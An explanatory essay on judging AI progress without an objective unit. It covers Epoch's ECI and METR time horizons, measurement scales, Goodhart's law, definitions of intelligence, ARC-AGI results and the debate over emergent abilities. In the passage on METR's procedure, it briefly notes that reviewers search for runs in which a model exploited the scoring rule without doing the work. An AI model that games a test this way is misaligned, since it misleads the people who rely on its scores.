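# Judging how large AI progress is without an objective measure of intelligence

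## Why AI progress is measured through proxies

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do, such as write a working program, prove a theorem or summarise a contract. Capability has no agreed unit comparable to the metre for length, and no instrument measures it directly. Researchers instead give AI systems tests, count the successes and use the results as proxies for capability. Arguments about whether AI has improved a lot or a little, or faster than before, are mostly about how well those results reflect capability.

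Two of the best-known measures of AI progress give very different results for the same few years. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score fitted to results on many tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a system is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The table compares Epoch AI's scores for four models with the time horizons that the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives for them in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

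| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |

On the ECI, these models gain about 0.8 to 1 point a month from each row to the next, a nearly steady rate. In working time, the gain is under 2 minutes a month from GPT-4 to o1, about 18 from o1 to GPT-5, and about 90 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The fuller records show similar patterns. Epoch AI fits a straight line of 14 points a year to the best "reasoning" models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) since September 2024, and one of 6 points a year to the best models without that ability. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did.

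Both columns rank the four models in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between models differ. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is the smallest in the table by ECI and easily the largest by hours. It added nine hours, which is three times the level AI had reached by GPT-5.

Both organisations' arithmetic is correct, and much of the contrast between their curves comes from the choice of vertical axis. By Epoch AI's account, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that relationship holds, a steady climb on the ECI appears as exponential growth when the time horizon is plotted in hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which turns every doubling into an equal step and puts the two measures on roughly comparable axes.

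*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the statistical model behind the ECI contains no information about dates, yet the capabilities it estimates rise linearly over time. Nobody built the trend in by hand, which is some reason to prefer the straight line. But this leaves open whether a point gained at 130 is the same amount of capability as a point gained at 150.

### What a benchmark score is

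A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares benchmarks to sets of standardised exams, with questions in mathematics or law, or texts to summarise. In the simplest case, the score is the share of tasks the system gets right. If a benchmark has 200 programming problems and a model's code passes the checks on 130 of them, the model scores 65%.

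Getting to that percentage takes many decisions. METR first connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through a task, and adjusts the set-up on a small practice set. It then runs the model six independent times on every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in total, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Afterwards, METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring rule without doing the work, and the reviewers decide whether to change any scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. The same model could well get a different score with a different scaffold or a tighter limit.

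Those 200 programming problems matter mainly as evidence of a construct, the abstract quality that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning, programming skill or intelligence. People cannot measure the construct directly, so they use the score as a proxy, or stand-in, for it.

### From the score to what people care about

Using a test score to judge what we want to know takes two inferences, as a school exam shows. A pupil's mathematics mark is evidence of how well the pupil answers that type of question under exam conditions, though the evidence is weaker if the paper was short or the pupil slept badly. Skill at exam questions is in turn evidence of what the teacher or employer wants to know, such as whether the pupil will cope with an engineering degree.

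Both inferences are fairly reliable for judging which pupil is better, but not by how much. A pupil with 60 marks is probably better at mathematics than a pupil with 40, but we wouldn't conclude that the first is 50% better, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

Sprint times for footballers separate the two inferences more clearly. A stopwatch measures running speed very well, and speed has a proper unit, so a scout can truthfully report that one player is 5% faster than another. But the scout wants to judge how good the players are at football. Speed helps, other things being equal, but so do passing, positioning and many other skills that a stopwatch doesn't measure, and a player who became 5% faster would not become 5% better at football. Measuring speed accurately doesn't make the inference from speed to football ability any more certain.

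Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that by 2018 language models were beating humans on a reading comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks. The scores were real, but they didn't show that the models could read well in any broader sense.

Language models also have something close to a sprint time, called log-perplexity. A model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and its log-perplexity is roughly how improbable it rated the actual next piece, on average. Lower is better, and zero would mean perfect prediction. In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common metric for AI developers and reported that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once log-perplexity fell to about 0.76. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator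 Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure but objected that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that it varies with how each developer cuts text into pieces. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's own graph but by 27 points on the ECI. Perplexity clearly tracks something that matters and has a cleaner scale than any exam, but a person who relied on it alone would have missed most of what changed between those two models.

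### Saturation

Even a good proxy works only over a certain range. Epoch AI notes that when scores on a benchmark are near 0% or 100%, models of widely different capability get almost the same result. A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so high that it no longer separates the best systems. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

When a benchmark saturates, its curve can flatten at, say, 97% and look like a slowdown in AI, even though the test has only run out of hard questions. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but as Second Thoughts explains, scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so the long trend line can't be extended. The ECI and the time horizon are both attempts to avoid this problem.

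They can still saturate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so few tasks remained that could show the upper limit of its ability. The 12 hours in the table is METR's estimate, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than its predecessors but that "it's hard to say how much better". In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November 2026 it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations, and according to the rest of its title, measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult.

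### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard terms for describing what conclusions a number can support. *On the theory of scales of measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales into four levels. Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales* describes them as a system for social scientists who study things they cannot simply count. The lowest level, nominal, covers numbers used only as labels, such as those on players' shirts. The other three levels are all relevant to claims about progress.

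An ordinal scale shows which of two things is greater but not by how much. Someone who sorts bowls of water by touch into cold, warm and hot is using an ordinal scale of temperature. Ranking minerals by which ones can scratch others also gives an ordinal scale, because it shows which mineral is harder but not how much harder.

On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

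A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. Length and temperature in kelvins are both measured on ratio scales. Temperatures of 20°C and 10°C are about 293 and 283 kelvins, so the warmer one is roughly 3.5% hotter.

Different claims about AI progress require different measurement scales. "Model B is better than model A" requires only an ordinal scale. "Progress has sped up" requires an interval scale because it compares the sizes of two gains. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, and so does "capability is growing exponentially" if it means growth by a constant percentage.

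Benchmark scores are raw scores, which Stevens classified as ordinal, alongside mineral hardness and street numbers, in the later version of his table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*. The table lists standard scores, which place a person relative to a population as IQ does, as interval, but with a question mark. A score of 40% on a benchmark means twice as many questions answered correctly as a score of 20%, but it doesn't follow that it means twice as much capability.

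The zero point on a multiple-choice test may mean little. With four options per question, guessing earns about 25%. One common correction, which Epoch AI applied to one of its datasets, subtracts the guessing rate and rescales what remains. Raw scores of 40% and 55% then become 20% and 40%. For the same answers, the better model's score is about 1.4 times the other's before the correction and twice the other's after it.

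The ECI is not meant to have a true zero. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150, and it calls absolute scores meaningless by themselves. Epoch AI does claim that the intervals are equal, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Time horizons have a true zero and real multiples, but these are primarily properties of human working time and may not carry over to capability.

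Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its modern users ignore early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis, particularly when they let the scheme dictate the design of statistical software. The distinctions can still be useful here, as long as we don't treat the type of scale as a fixed property of a number. The same 40% is on a ratio scale as a measure of questions answered, but without further argument it is at most on an ordinal scale as a measure of capability.

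### Goodhart's law and the missing unit

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track once people optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart put forward the original version in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy. A central bank may notice that the quantity of money moves together with some other part of the economy, and try to steer the economy by controlling the quantity of money. Goodhart observed that such statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control, because banks and borrowers adapt. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities, gave the law the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists familiar cases, including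 schools that teach to the test and programmers who write long, repetitive code when managers reward them by the line. AI developers have a similar incentive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. This rivalry is a reason to check whether the scores still track what they were meant to track, though it doesn't prove that they have stopped doing so.

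This problem and the lack of a unit can each occur without the other. People often confuse them, perhaps because both lead people to complain that benchmarks mislead.

A measure can be corrupted even when its units are sound, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Exhaust emissions are measured in grams, on a scale with a true zero. But in 2015, according to Issues in Science and Technology, the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's engineers had written software to recognise an emissions test and alter the car's performance during it. This made the readings worthless as a guide to what the cars emitted on the road.

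Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal increases in difficulty, even when the times are accurate and nobody cheats. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people take. Fithian allowed the line to curve and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI over that range. As a result, moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

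The remedies differ too. Secret questions, fresh tests and reviewers who look for exploits all help against corruption, but they don't make the step from 60% to 70% equal to the step from 70% to 80%. A better-spaced scale would not stop a developer from training towards the test.

### What a judge of a progress claim has to settle

Readers can assess a claim that an AI system has improved a lot, a little, or faster than before by asking the following questions in order. The order saves effort because there is little point in asking whether progress has doubled if the score can only rank models, or in converting a score into hours if the test measures the wrong thing.

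1. What is the claim about? "Better at closed programming tasks" and "more intelligent" need different evidence.
2. What kind of size does it assert: an order, a comparison of gains, or a multiple? Can the number support that for capability, and not only for questions answered?
3. Does the test measure the capability in its name, over a range where it still separates the models in question?
4. Has anyone had the motive and the means to raise the score without raising the capability?
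5. If the claim spans several tests, how did the analysts join them, and which of their assumptions fixed the spacing between scores?
6. If the result comes in an outside unit such as hours of human work, what did the conversion assume about the people and the tasks?
7. Has real work changed by anything like the amount that the score suggests?

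## Saying what is to be measured: definitions of intelligence

People who call a new AI system a big advance often mean that it is more intelligent. A precise enough definition of intelligence might supply the missing unit of measurement, and we would no longer need proxies. Several researchers have attempted such a definition. Their definitions differ a great deal, but each requires someone to decide which tasks count and how much, and the size of any improvement depends on those decisions.

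### Reward in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent is the system being tested, and an environment is anything the agent can act on that sends back observations and rewards. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and earns a dollar for each correct guess.

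They define the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning every environment that a computer program could describe.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A program needs a computer to run on, and theorists call the chosen computer the reference machine.
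- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

The weights have to differ because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. On a test that shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

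The definition ranks easy cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue would get little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher overall.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, however, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. An approximation could be good enough, and Legg and Veness (2011) built one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, treated each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned.

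The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists, while one resembling Prolog gives more weight to environments with logical rules. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But K is in the exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

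The choice of machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a card game, and agent B earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game. On a machine where the maze takes 5 bits to describe and the card game takes 8, A scores about 0.029 and B about 0.007. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, A scores about 0.007 and B about 0.029.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score almost without limit. For any computable rule for choosing actions, even "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. On a reference machine that gives this environment enough weight, an agent that follows the rule scores as close to the maximum as you like. Conversely, the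 theoretical agent that scores highest on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they may well be right. But a measure of intelligence needs a rule for choosing the machine, and Leike and Hutter report that the best-known attempt to find one failed. The zero point is also a convention. An agent that acts at random scores zero in Legg and Veness's test, but Leike and Hutter consider it natural to set the machine up so that the same agent scores one half. So even if we could calculate the scores, "twice as intelligent" would have no fixed meaning.

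### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) begins by criticizing the use of skill tests to measure intelligence. We can safely infer that a person who plays chess very well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a machine would need the same general abilities to play well, such as planning and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without them, and what its builders learned was of little use outside similar board games.

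Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill for a machine by writing knowledge of the task into it or by giving it practically unlimited practice. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its public release weaker players found reliable ways to beat it.

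Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the final test demands something different from what worked in practice. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the information in a solution. Suppose two systems start with 0.2 of the solution to the same task and reach the same skill, but one needs 0.2 of experience to get there and the other needs 0.6. The totals below the line are 0.4 and 0.8, so on this task the first system is twice as intelligent.

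No one can calculate exact values from Chollet's formula, although it looks like the ratio scale that benchmark scores lack. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it depends on the length of the shortest program, which is impossible to calculate exactly. The "value" term is a number that somebody assigns to each task, and Chollet says that it sets a subjective frame of reference. For human-like intelligence, tasks that matter to people get high values and tasks irrelevant to human life get none.

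Researchers also disagree about whether efficiency belongs in the definition. Legg and Hutter consider limits on resources either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Their example concerns computing resources, while Chollet's formula counts information, and both sides agree that fast learning from data should raise the score. They mainly disagree about a system that performs superbly after enormous preparation.

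The distinction matters when someone claims that a system will cope with work that nobody prepared it for. For many practical purposes it doesn't matter. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A company that only wants its invoices sorted has no reason to care how many examples the model saw in training.

### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Along with the definition, Chollet published a benchmark now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with a hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets three attempts to draw the correct output for a new grid. The rules rely on ideas that Chollet considers nearly innate in people, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

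ARC-AGI-1's score is the share of puzzles solved, not Chollet's ratio. The test is designed to limit priors and useful practice, so that success has to come from learning on the spot.

In 2019, Chollet knew of no machine learning method that seemed able to tackle ARC-AGI-1. Seven years later, the test is saturated. *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, lists ten models dated June to November 2026 that all score 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles, those ten models score between 89.2% and 95.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scoring highest.

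Progress was just as fast in the foundation's annual competition, where entries run offline on hidden puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

By Chollet's definition, the same score can indicate more or less intelligence, depending on how a system achieved it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, very few by current standards, that trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in a few hours and solved about 76% of a public set. The score could reflect remarkably efficient learning, since the model had read none of the internet. It could also reflect its designers' choices, since they built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and created more training puzzles by altering existing ones, which is close to what Chollet calls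 "buying" skill. The model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which favours the second explanation.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a human, specifically the second-best of ten first-time players. For each level the score is

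(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. This brings the benchmark closer to Chollet's definition, because actions are a form of experience and a system that needs fewer of them scores higher. It still ignores everything the model absorbed in training.

The square also makes the same proportional improvement look larger when a system is closer to human efficiency. Halving the number of actions raises a system's score on a level from 1% to 4% if it started at ten times the human's number, but from 25% to 100% if it started at twice the human's number. Part of the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores may come from this formula.

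At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize, OpenAI, The Decoder and Faisal. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The OpenAI and Google models got their highest scores in set-ups that also preserve the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
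| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Between July and September, OpenAI's score rose eightfold in the first column and 2.6-fold in the second. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold, while GPT-6.2 leads in the other column.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. Its researchers traced much of the poor performance to the scaffold, which threw away the model's reasoning after every action. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer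 but rules out scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He has good reason to exclude them, since The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Even without such a scaffold, developers can prepare a model for a type of puzzle. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, almost four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse than it when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but don't prove that it happened, and the model's reasoning may have improved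 too.

ARC Prize's choice of tasks limits what these rising scores can show. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says that its benchmarks measure the remaining gap. It therefore looks for tasks that people can do and current AI can't, so each new version tends to start with low scores. The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months was very fast progress at these games, but it doesn't measure how fast capability grew overall, because the test left out everything that models could already do in March 2026. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

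### Ten human abilities with equal weights

Another approach takes its list of abilities from psychology. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to an AI's total score.

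| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The breakdown is useful because it shows that GPT-5 had gained a lot in mathematics and reasoning but still could not store new long-term memories. The totals are harder to defend, because nothing in the psychology implies that hearing and mathematics deserve the same weight. Equal weights favour breadth, which is only one of several reasonable aims.

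An employer who wants help with office work might give 20 points each to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and divide the remaining 40 equally among the other seven abilities. Someone who wants an assistant that learns on the job might instead give 20 points to each of the three memory abilities and divide the remaining 40 equally among the other seven.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
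|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% | 30 points |
| More for academic abilities | 41% | 74% | 33 points |
| More for memory | 24% | 44% | 20 points |

Depending on how the ten abilities are weighted, GPT-5 could be three-quarters of the way to AGI or less than halfway. Putting all the weight on mathematics would give it 100%, and putting it all on memory storage would give it 0%. But no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 does at least as well on all ten abilities.

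Weights matter more for models than for people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but a model can get full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage.

The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so solving an open problem, as OpenAI says a later model did, would add nothing to the total. A judge could use these percentages to estimate how much of the human range AI covers, but not to measure progress beyond it.

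### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the concept of intelligence altogether. They argue that people who test AI for intelligence usually assume that we want systems that are good at many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent this, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains the results. They think only the first assumption is needed. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated range.

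As part of their case, they compared models' results on ARC-AGI with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and on practical tests such as question answering. Models that did better on ARC-AGI often did not do better on the others. This is a good reason not to treat ARC-AGI scores as a guide to usefulness. It is weaker evidence against the concept of intelligence, since voters may prefer an answer for its style.

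They also imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares the robot for only handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that serves all three sports. The third works on performance in all three and succeeds. The example is less convincing because the successful engineer knows the full list of sports in advance.

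Someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how often each one comes up, and these choices can change which model counts as more general. Suppose model A succeeds at 90% of programming tasks and 40% of image tasks, and model B at 60% of both. If programming makes up 80% of the tasks and images the rest, A's generality is 80% and B's is 60%. If images make up 80%, A drops to 50% and B stays at 60%. Dhar and colleagues accept that evaluators must specify a diverse and representative sample, but that leaves open what the sample should represent.

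Because an average can hide failures on easy tasks, they add a second measure. They plot a model's success rate against task difficulty, calculate how widely its successes are spread, and use 1 divided by the spread as a measure of generality. A model that succeeds reliably up to some difficulty and then fails has a small spread, and so a high generality score.

This number can fall as models improve. Under the formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond scores about one thirty-second as high as a model that solves everything only up to difficulty 1. The result also depends on how we space the difficulty scale. So the second measure may help describe a model's pattern of failures, but it can't measure progress by itself.

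The proposal still has an advantage over a definition of intelligence because it makes the choice of tasks explicit. If people use AI for different work next year, evaluators can change the mix of tasks and say so. They then have to retest the older models on the new mix.

### What to write down before looking at a score

No definition of intelligence settles which tasks count, so the person judging progress has to decide, ideally in writing and before seeing any results. Otherwise they can too easily pick the task weights or the scaffold that gives the answer they expect.

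Suppose a vendor tells a law firm that a new model is far better than the one the firm uses. The firm might first write down the work it wants the model to do, for example 60% summarising contracts, 30% finding missing clauses and 10% drafting. It should then say whether it wants skill at familiar kinds of contracts or the ability to learn unfamiliar ones quickly. To measure the ability to learn, the test needs kinds of contracts that the developer could not have prepared for, and a limit on how many examples the model is given first.

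The note should also specify which scaffold and tools the models may use, the spending limit per contract, and whether the old model gets the same set-up as the new one. Finally, the firm should decide what "far better" would mean for its work. It might require that lawyers find half as many errors to correct, with no increase in serious ones.

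## Deciding whether a score can show how much better

Suppose the law firm tries three successive models on the same contracts, and they get 50%, 75% and 90% right. The firm can record the results as percentages, as odds (successes per failure) or as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Each scale gives a different answer about whether progress is speeding up.

| Model | Percentage | Odds | Log-odds |
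|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| Third | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| Gains | 25, then 15 | 2, then 6 | 1.10, then 1.10 |
| Apparent trend | Slowing | Speeding up | Steady |

All three columns hold the same information, since anyone can convert one into another. The conversions keep the models in order but stretch some gaps and shrink others. Log-odds are convenient for statisticians because they treat successes and failures symmetrically and have no ceiling at 100%, but that doesn't show that going from 50% to 75% took the same amount of capability as going from 75% to 90%.

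The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that each type of scale permits only certain conversions. An interval scale permits only multiplication by a positive number and a constant shift. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does both, and equal rises in temperature stay equal. An ordinal scale permits any conversion that preserves the order. So anyone who uses the first column to argue that progress has slowed needs a reason to reject the other two. Without such a reason, "large", "small", "faster" and "slower" have no fixed meaning.

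Only the order of the scores stays the same under every conversion, but that is enough to support several useful claims. The gain from the first model to the third is larger than the gain from the second to the third, because it also includes the gain from the first to the second. If a cheaper model reaches 75% eight months after the second model did, it is eight months behind at that level in every column, and that lag has a proper unit even if the scores don't.

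A specific use can also justify a scale. If every faulty contract costs the firm the same amount to repair, percentage points measure the savings. On 100 contracts, the second model saves 25 repairs and the third saves another 15. If the firm instead wants to leave the model unattended until it makes a mistake, it should look at the average number of contracts per mistake, which goes from 2 to 4 to 10. Both measures can tell the firm how much better a model is for its purposes, but the first upgrade is bigger in repairs saved and the second is bigger in contracts per mistake.

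Averaging scores across tests can make even the ranking of two models depend on the scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on one test and 90% on another, while model B scores 72% on both. B has the higher average percentage, 72 against 70, but A has the higher average log-odds, 1.10 against 0.94.

### Emergent abilities

A dispute about large language models shows how much conclusions can depend on the choice of scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On many tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size, and then larger ones did far better. Researchers could not have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried people concerned with safety, because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

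*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule produced most of the jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many benchmarks use exact-match scoring, which gives a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, a 20-token answer is entirely right with probability p²⁰.

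| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 98% | 67% | 0.4 |

The gains are 5 points and then 3 when measured per token, but 24 points and then 31 when measured by exact match. The effect is even stronger at lower accuracy. A model that gets each token right half the time gets a whole answer right about once in a million tries, while a model at 80% per token does so about 1.2% of the time. On a test of 50 questions, the 80% model would score zero more often than not, so a very large improvement per token could look like no improvement.

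Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the tokens in an answer are not independent, so they also tested the idea on real models. They had GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the outputs by exact match, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance by exact match.

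Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had labelled emergent abilities by hand. Over 92% of the labelled cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit or none. For one family of models, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with one that used the probability the model gave to each option, and the jumps in score disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

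Later work found some jumps that a gentler scoring rule doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and a standard measure of prediction error all began to improve only once the models' loss (their error at predicting text) fell below a certain level. This is stronger evidence of a jump than a steep curve is, because converting scores to another scale can change how steep a slope is but can't turn a flat stretch into a slope.

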